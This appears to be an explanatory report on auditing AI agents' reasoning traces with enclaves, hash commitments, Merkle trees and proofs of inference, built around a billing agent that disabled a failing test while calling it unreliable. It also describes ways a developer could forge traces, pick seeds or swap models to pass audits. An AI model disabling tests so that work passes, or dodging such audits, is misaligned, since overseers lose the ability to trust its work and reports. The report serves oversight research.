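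Enclaves have had security flaws. Researchers have inferred secrets from patterns in timing or encrypted memory, and have disrupted enclaves by interfering with the processor or its memory. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, and each party can refuse to send data to a chip with outdated software. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. This would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one enclave could then expose the model and the traces.

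Very large models add another difficulty because they may need many machines. Asad and Grunseid measured speed on only one machine and didn't test whether its protection could withstand an attack. They explain that the protection blocks the fastest way of moving data between GPUs in different machines and forces the data through a slower encrypted route, but they didn't measure the slowdown. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between GPUs could also reveal how a model is built. The evidence therefore supports auditing a model that fits on one machine, but the speed and security of auditing the largest models remain uncertain.

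### Code that could carry traces out

The auditor's program has to read the trace, so it could also try to copy it. Blocking network access and restricting the output to a fixed number of counts limits what the program can send. The developer can also inspect the code before approving it.

Approving code is harder when a developer wants to keep the software that runs its model secret, because the auditor still needs to know that this software won't send the edits back to the developer. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. In the Gemini pilot, Google's software depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. AVERI accepted this after Google explained the problem.

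*Attestable Audit* (2026) points out that when code is secret, attestation shows only that something with a particular hash is running. This paper, from Acompany's Confidential Computing Lab, is unrelated to Schnabl and colleagues' similarly named system. It proposes checking the secret source code inside another enclave, which would sign the results together with the code's hash. The prototype uses Bandit, which looks for security problems in Python code. Such automated checks can find known kinds of flaws but can't prove that none remain.

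Human review takes a lot of labor. In 2025, ten consultants from the security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for running AI models on private data in protected hardware. The review excluded the underlying platform, which uses AMD's enclave technology. A review that large would be excessive for one disabled test, but could make sense for a standard program that hundreds of audits reused.

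### Changing the experiment partway through

Auditors often think of a better experiment after seeing the results of the last one. But attestation provides a hash of the program as it was when the enclave started, so if the auditor could log in and run new commands, the hash would no longer cover everything the enclave was doing.

The simplest solution for the billing audit is to treat edits as data. The approved program could accept a sentence number, a replacement and a number of reruns, and return a count. The auditor could then choose each edit after seeing the previous result, within the agreed limit on leakage, and neither side would have to review new code. Measuring something else, such as whether the agent admits to skipping the test, would need a new program and another round of approval.

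Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, give the user, here the auditor, more freedom by dividing the enclave into two parts. The user writes and runs code in an untrusted part that receives only references to the private data. The attested part operates on the data itself and labels each result by sensitivity. It releases sensitive results only after an approved function has made them safe, for example by removing names or adding random noise to a statistic. It also records every operation and produces a cryptographic proof that each one followed the rules, without revealing the user's code.

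Bing and colleagues tested this with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It added less than 5% to the running time of an ordinary enclave for training and less than 17% for data analysis. The proof shows that the auditor followed the secrecy rules, but not that the experiment was sound. Those rules would normally withhold the raw text that might give the auditor a new idea. An auditor with no hypothesis may therefore need to read the original trace under structured access first, then use the enclave for the thousands of reruns.

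### Whether the audited model is the deployed one

The model's parameters enter the enclave as data, after attestation has identified the program. The program can hash them and include the hash in the signed results. The hash identifies the parameters the auditor tested, but the developer could have supplied a better-behaved version than the one its customers use.

Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from enclaves as well. Before the service starts, the enclave's program compares the model's hash with the one from the audit and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the customer's prompt and the audit result. With such a service, the billing company could check that its agent was running on the audited model.

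This would require developers to move their ordinary services into enclaves, which is becoming more realistic. In June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had worked with Apple, Intel and Nvidia to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a protected service for AI requests, on Google's machines. Such services are designed to keep users' data from the operator. To support audits, they would also have to show users which model answered.

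Matching parameters would not be enough. The signed results should also identify the standing instructions, sampling settings, safety filters and tools, because the same model can behave differently when these change. Compression raises a similar problem. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a developer audit a compressed model and prove that it came from the full one, but not that the two behave in the same way. Compression could easily change the rate at which an agent disables a test by a few percentage points, which is as much as the effect the auditor is trying to measure.

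Even a perfect match with today's service would not show which model was running when the billing agent disabled the test. To show that, the developer would need to have committed to the model's hash before anyone disputed the agent's actions.

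## Commitments and proofs that a trace is genuine

A developer can fix a model or a trace in advance, without revealing it, by publishing a commitment. This is a short value computed from the hidden record. For a trace m, the developer picks a random value r, say 256 bits long, and computes

c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The developer gives c to the customer or publishes it, and keeps r and m. If a dispute arises, it shows r and m to the auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result is c.

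*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which concerns audits of private models, defines two properties that a commitment needs. A commitment c is *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the record m, and *binding* if nobody can feasibly open it to two different records. The hash function makes it binding, since finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The random value r makes it hiding. Without r, a competitor could hash guesses such as "This test is unreliable" and "This test is inconvenient" and see which one matched the commitment.

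In the billing case, the commitment has to exist before the company complains. If the server sends c with every reply, the company holds it from the moment the agent acts, and the developer can't later swap "inconvenient" for "unreliable". The developer should also sign c, because otherwise the company could invent a value and accuse the developer of failing to open it.

### One value for millions of traces

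A Merkle tree combines many commitments into one. *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data marketplaces, gives the standard construction. The developer hashes each trace together with its position in the list to form a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. To open one trace, the developer supplies the trace and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path to the root. With 10 million traces, the path has 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Each leaf also needs its own random value, to prevent somebody from testing guesses about other traces against the neighbouring hashes that each opening reveals.

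Each leaf can hold less than a whole trace. *MemMark* (2026), a system for tracking an agent's long-term memory, commits to each decision separately and signs one root per session. A developer that committed to each sentence this way could show an auditor one sentence and prove that it belonged to the original trace, while keeping the rest secret. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses the same technique for arms control, where a state might commit to a full declaration of its warheads and reveal only a few entries for inspection.

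Opening a random sample can reveal widespread tampering. Suppose a developer commits to 10 million traces and afterwards alters 5% of them. The altered traces no longer match the root. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

or about 95%. The total number of traces hardly matters. For the same confidence, the auditor needs 299 openings if the developer altered 1% of the traces, and 2,995 if it altered 0.1%. The auditor must choose the sample after receiving the root, and has to count a "lost" trace as a failure, or the developer could lose exactly the ones it changed.

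Random sampling is very unlikely to find a single altered trace. If the developer changed only the billing trace, 60 random openings would find it 0.0006% of the time. An auditor investigating a known incident should ask for the trace of that incident directly.

A sample also can't reveal a trace that the developer never put in the tree. Customers can help detect such omissions, because each holds the commitments that came with their replies and can ask for the path from each one to the root. They also need to know that everyone received the same root, since a developer could show one to customers and another to auditors. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, cites as a precedent Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs for website certificates. It also notes that Amazon's CloudTrail logs rely on trust in Amazon, which doesn't help when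 the operator is a party to the dispute. An AI developer that kept the only copy of its own roots would be in the same position, so an outside body should hold them too.

### Why a sealed block is not already a commitment

The billing company already holds sealed reasoning blocks that it received when the agent acted. These can't be relied on as commitments that the developer opens by revealing the key, because authenticated encryption protects key holders against everyone else, while a commitment has to protect an auditor against the key holder.

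AES-GCM, one of the most common forms of authenticated encryption, shows the difference. For encrypted blocks C₁ to Cₘ, and with no accompanying data, its tag is

T = C₁Hᵐ⁺¹ + C₂Hᵐ + … + CₘH² + LH + S

where L encodes the length, H is now a number derived from the key, S depends on the key and the nonce, and the arithmetic takes place in a finite field. Somebody who knows two keys can require the same tag under both. That gives one linear equation, so they can choose every block but one and solve for the last. The resulting ciphertext passes the check under either key and decrypts to a different message under each. ChaCha20-Poly1305, another widely used standard, has the same weakness.

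This became a practical problem in encrypted messaging, where the platform can't read messages and so needs a way to check that a reported message is the one the sender wrote. Facebook's solution, message franking, attaches a commitment to each message. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) reports that Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart had formalised the kind of encryption this requires, but that Facebook used ordinary AES-GCM for images and videos because the secure schemes were slower. Dodis and colleagues broke that part of the system by building attachments that showed the recipient an abusive image the recipient could not report.

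The attack would be harder with reasoning traces than with image files. Once the developer has chosen the text that a block decrypts to under one key, decrypting it with the second key usually produces gibberish. An attacker can hide gibberish in parts of an image file that a viewer skips, but plain text has no such parts. With AES-GCM, the developer would also have to prepare the attack when it sealed the block, before it knew that anyone would complain. An honestly sealed block would therefore be difficult to pass off later as something else.

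Having to reveal the key is a bigger obstacle. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green moved sealed blocks from one account to another at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and inferred that each company probably used a single key for all customers. Anthropic has since tied blocks to accounts on several models, but it could do this without giving each account its own key. If the key is still shared, revealing it to the billing auditor would expose every other customer's reasoning. Without the key, the auditor has to trust the developer about what the block contains.

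Facebook's scheme for ordinary text messages suggests a solution. The sender's software generates a fresh random value, uses it to compute a commitment to the message, and encrypts the value along with the message. Facebook signs the commitment without reading the message. To report abuse, a recipient reveals the message and the random value to Facebook, which checks them against the commitment it signed.

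An AI developer could seal the random value r in the encrypted block with the trace and send the commitment c outside the block, with a signature. For an audit, the company would return the block, the developer would decrypt it, and the auditor would check the trace and r against c. This would add about 100 bytes to each block. The developer wouldn't need to reveal an encryption key or keep a copy of the trace, so the method would suit customers who forbid storage. A dishonest developer could still send a c that matches no trace, and the company couldn't detect this because it can't look inside the block. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance that a failed opening counts against the developer.

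### Editing a copy

With commitments, the original trace can stay fixed while an auditor changes a copy. The arrangement described here is analysis and not a published proposal. The original has the commitment c₀. When the auditor edits a copy, the server computes

c₁ = H(r₁ ‖ c₀ ‖ k ‖ e ‖ m₁)

where k is the position of the edit, e identifies the editor, and m₁ is the edited text. Because c₀ is part of the calculation, the copy is permanently linked to its parent. Programmers already rely on this structure in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of software, where every saved version contains the hash of the one before.

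| Record | Contents | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| A | The billing agent's transcript, as the model wrote it | None |
| B | A copy with "This test is unreliable" paraphrased | A |
| C | A copy that calls the test reliable | A |
| D | 1,000 reruns from the original sentence | A |
| E | 1,000 reruns from the paraphrase | B |
| F | 1,000 reruns from the opposite claim | C |

If someone published record C as the agent's real reasoning, anyone who held the commitment to A could see that C didn't match it. The auditor could make hundreds of copies without weakening the evidence of what the agent originally wrote.

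The closest published design is *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), which preserves evidence about exchanges between AI agents. It commits to the records and to the relationships between them, and tags each kind of commitment differently so that nobody can present one as the other. A developer could add "edited copy of" as another relationship, though *A2A-ForensicTrace* addresses runtime evidence, not experiments.

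Before the first rerun, the auditor could also commit to a plan that names the suspect sentence, the replacements and the number of runs. Opening the plan afterwards would prove that the auditor hadn't chosen the sentence because its result looked interesting. Each entry in the experiment log could include the hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry would leave a mismatch at the next. This works only if someone other than the log's keeper holds the latest hash, because the keeper could otherwise hide the deletion by recomputing all the later hashes.

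### Checking a rerun

These commitments fix the text of the reruns but don't show which model produced that text. To check that, an auditor needs a commitment to the model's weights, the exact text the model received, its settings, and the random numbers used to choose its tokens.

Software can generate all of those random numbers from one starting value, the seed. In a common method, the model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, the software draws a noise value gᵢ from the seed, and the next token is the one with the highest

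ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where T is the temperature. Anyone with the same scores and the same seed gets the same token.

The developer shouldn't choose the seeds alone. Suppose the agent disables the test in 40% of reruns. If the developer tried two seeds for each rerun and kept a run that repaired the code whenever there was one, the reported rate would fall to 0.4², or 16%, even though every run was genuine. To prevent this, the auditor can supply a random number for each rerun after the developer has committed to the model, and have the software derive the seed from that number.

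Even with the same seed, two machines may not produce the same text. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If this changes one token, the rest of the text can change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

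Karvonen and colleagues therefore feed the recorded output back into a trusted copy of the model instead of regenerating the text. At each position, they check which token the seed would have selected given the preceding text, so a small numerical difference at one position doesn't carry over to the rest. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in their experiments. When a token didn't match, they measured how far its score fell below that of the token the seed would have selected, and averaged this over many tokens. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished an honest provider from one that had compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. It also takes less compute than generating the text again, because a model can process existing text several times faster than it can write.

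An auditor could also apply this test to the original trace if the developer had recorded the seed. The test would detect an invented paragraph, because the seed would have produced different words. It might miss a single changed word, because one token carries too little information for a reliable verdict. In an edited copy, the auditor should test only the text after the edit, because the model didn't write the replacement.

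Some other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal states. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these show only that the model could have processed a text. A forger could write any trace, run the model over it, and submit valid fingerprints.

Exact reproduction is becoming more practical. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, checks it with a deterministic calculation before releasing it, and rolls back the output when the two disagree. But any check by recomputation requires access to the weights and the unencrypted trace. For a closed model, the check must therefore be run by the developer, by a trusted institute, or inside an enclave with hardware attestation.

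### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced an output, and the checker doesn't have to rely on a chip manufacturer. The developer's software expresses the model's calculations as equations between integers, commits to all the intermediate values, and proves that these values satisfy the equations.

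A language model's computation is mostly matrix multiplication, and every entry in a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which many of these systems use to check such sums. Suppose the prover claims that a function f, added up over all 2ⁿ combinations of n bits, gives v. The prover first sends a polynomial g(X) that leaves the first bit as a variable and sums over the others. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = v, picks a random number s, and asks the prover to justify g(s), which is a sum with half as many terms. After n rounds, only one value of f is left, and the checker compares it with the commitment. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. A prover who starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial, which agrees with the true one at only a few points, so a random s almost always exposes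 it.

The checker does little work, but the prover must account for every intermediate value in the model. In *Sable*, a proof system published in November 2026, Solberg (2026) estimates that a run of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model produces about 600 billion values to commit to.

Generating proofs has nonetheless become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the model Anthropic tested took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, or 1,000 in about nine seconds. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype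 for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an unrelated project despite its name, describes a system that also covers hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. The table compares these systems with the earlier zkLLM (2024).

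| System | Test | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights | Covers random choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Under 200 kB | Yes | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | 19 MB | Yes | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No | Yes |
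| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MB | By design, but the secrecy proof for this version is unfinished | Yes, by spot checks |

None of these tests matches the billing audit, in which each rerun has 50,000 tokens of history and 5,000 new ones. Sable's longest test was 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve works on windows of 1,024. Solberg notes that, by default, FlashProve proves only that the last token was the model's most likely choice. The billing agent, however, chooses its tokens partly at random. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a coding assistant's run in under 100 seconds, but Xia and colleagues list it as using GPT-2 and 512 tokens.

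If the auditor could shorten the reruns to 4,096 tokens on a model like Qwen2.5-32B, proving all 8,000 with Sable would take about 206 hours on one GPU and cost about $510 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents each. The developer could instead commit to every rerun and then prove only a random sample. Sixty proofs, costing less than $4, would give a 95% chance of catching a developer that had used another model for 5% of the reruns.

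But that sample is too small for the audit. If 5% of the reruns were changed, all in one of two equal groups, the difference between the groups could shift by up to 10 percentage points, more than the 6-point effect in the earlier example. With 299 proofs, costing about $19, the auditor could limit the possible shift to 2 points with the same confidence.

Sable is meant for open-weight models. Each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. An audit with 8,000 proofs would use over 40% of that limit. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published in March 2026, describes a much faster method that also gives up some secrecy. The prover commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only some of them, along with some of the weights,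 whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. The method relies on statistical assumptions about how models differ.

Another difficulty is that both Sable and FlashProve prove a version of the model rewritten in integer arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the ordinary one on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagrees at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Many of these disagreements are probably harmless, but they could plausibly cause a change of several percentage points in how often an agent disables a test. A developer can avoid the discrepancy by serving the integer version to its customers. Solberg found that this version ran about as fast as a compressed 8-bit model with one conversation at a time, and generated text at 79% of that model's speed with 32.

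Song avoids the integer version by checking randomly chosen parts of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. This leaves a tolerance wide enough that, under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The sentence "This test is unreliable" would be around 0.1% of a 5,000-token trace, so this kind of proof could show that a reply came from roughly the right model but not that the model wrote that sentence.

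The proof software might also not do what its designers intended. Anthropic's team checked FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. An auditor relying on FlashProve would need somebody to compare them.

### Genuine records of false statements

A commitment fixes whatever the developer puts into it, true or false. If OpenAI had committed to the Hugging Face agents' records while the agents worked, the commitment would have fixed the falsified tool results as firmly as the true ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes the same limit for chained logs, which protect only the entries made before an attacker takes control. A developer that publishes a root once a day has up to a day to rewrite a trace. Sending a commitment with each reply reduces that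 to seconds, but the developer could still write a false trace from the start.

A proof of inference would make such a forgery much harder, because the developer would have to show that the committed model produced the trace. But it would not verify text that came from outside the model, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs. If the billing company's software had wrongly reported to the agent that a test failed, the proof would show only that the model had reasoned from that result. The auditor would need the company's own test logs to find the error.

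An auditor should get the provider's commitment to a model before choosing the tests. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* depicts a certification process in which the provider sees the audit data before it commits. The provider could then choose or train a model to pass that particular audit, and the commitment would bind it to a model that may behave well only on the test questions.

Even a perfect proof that the committed model wrote "This test is unreliable" would leave open whether that sentence caused the edit.
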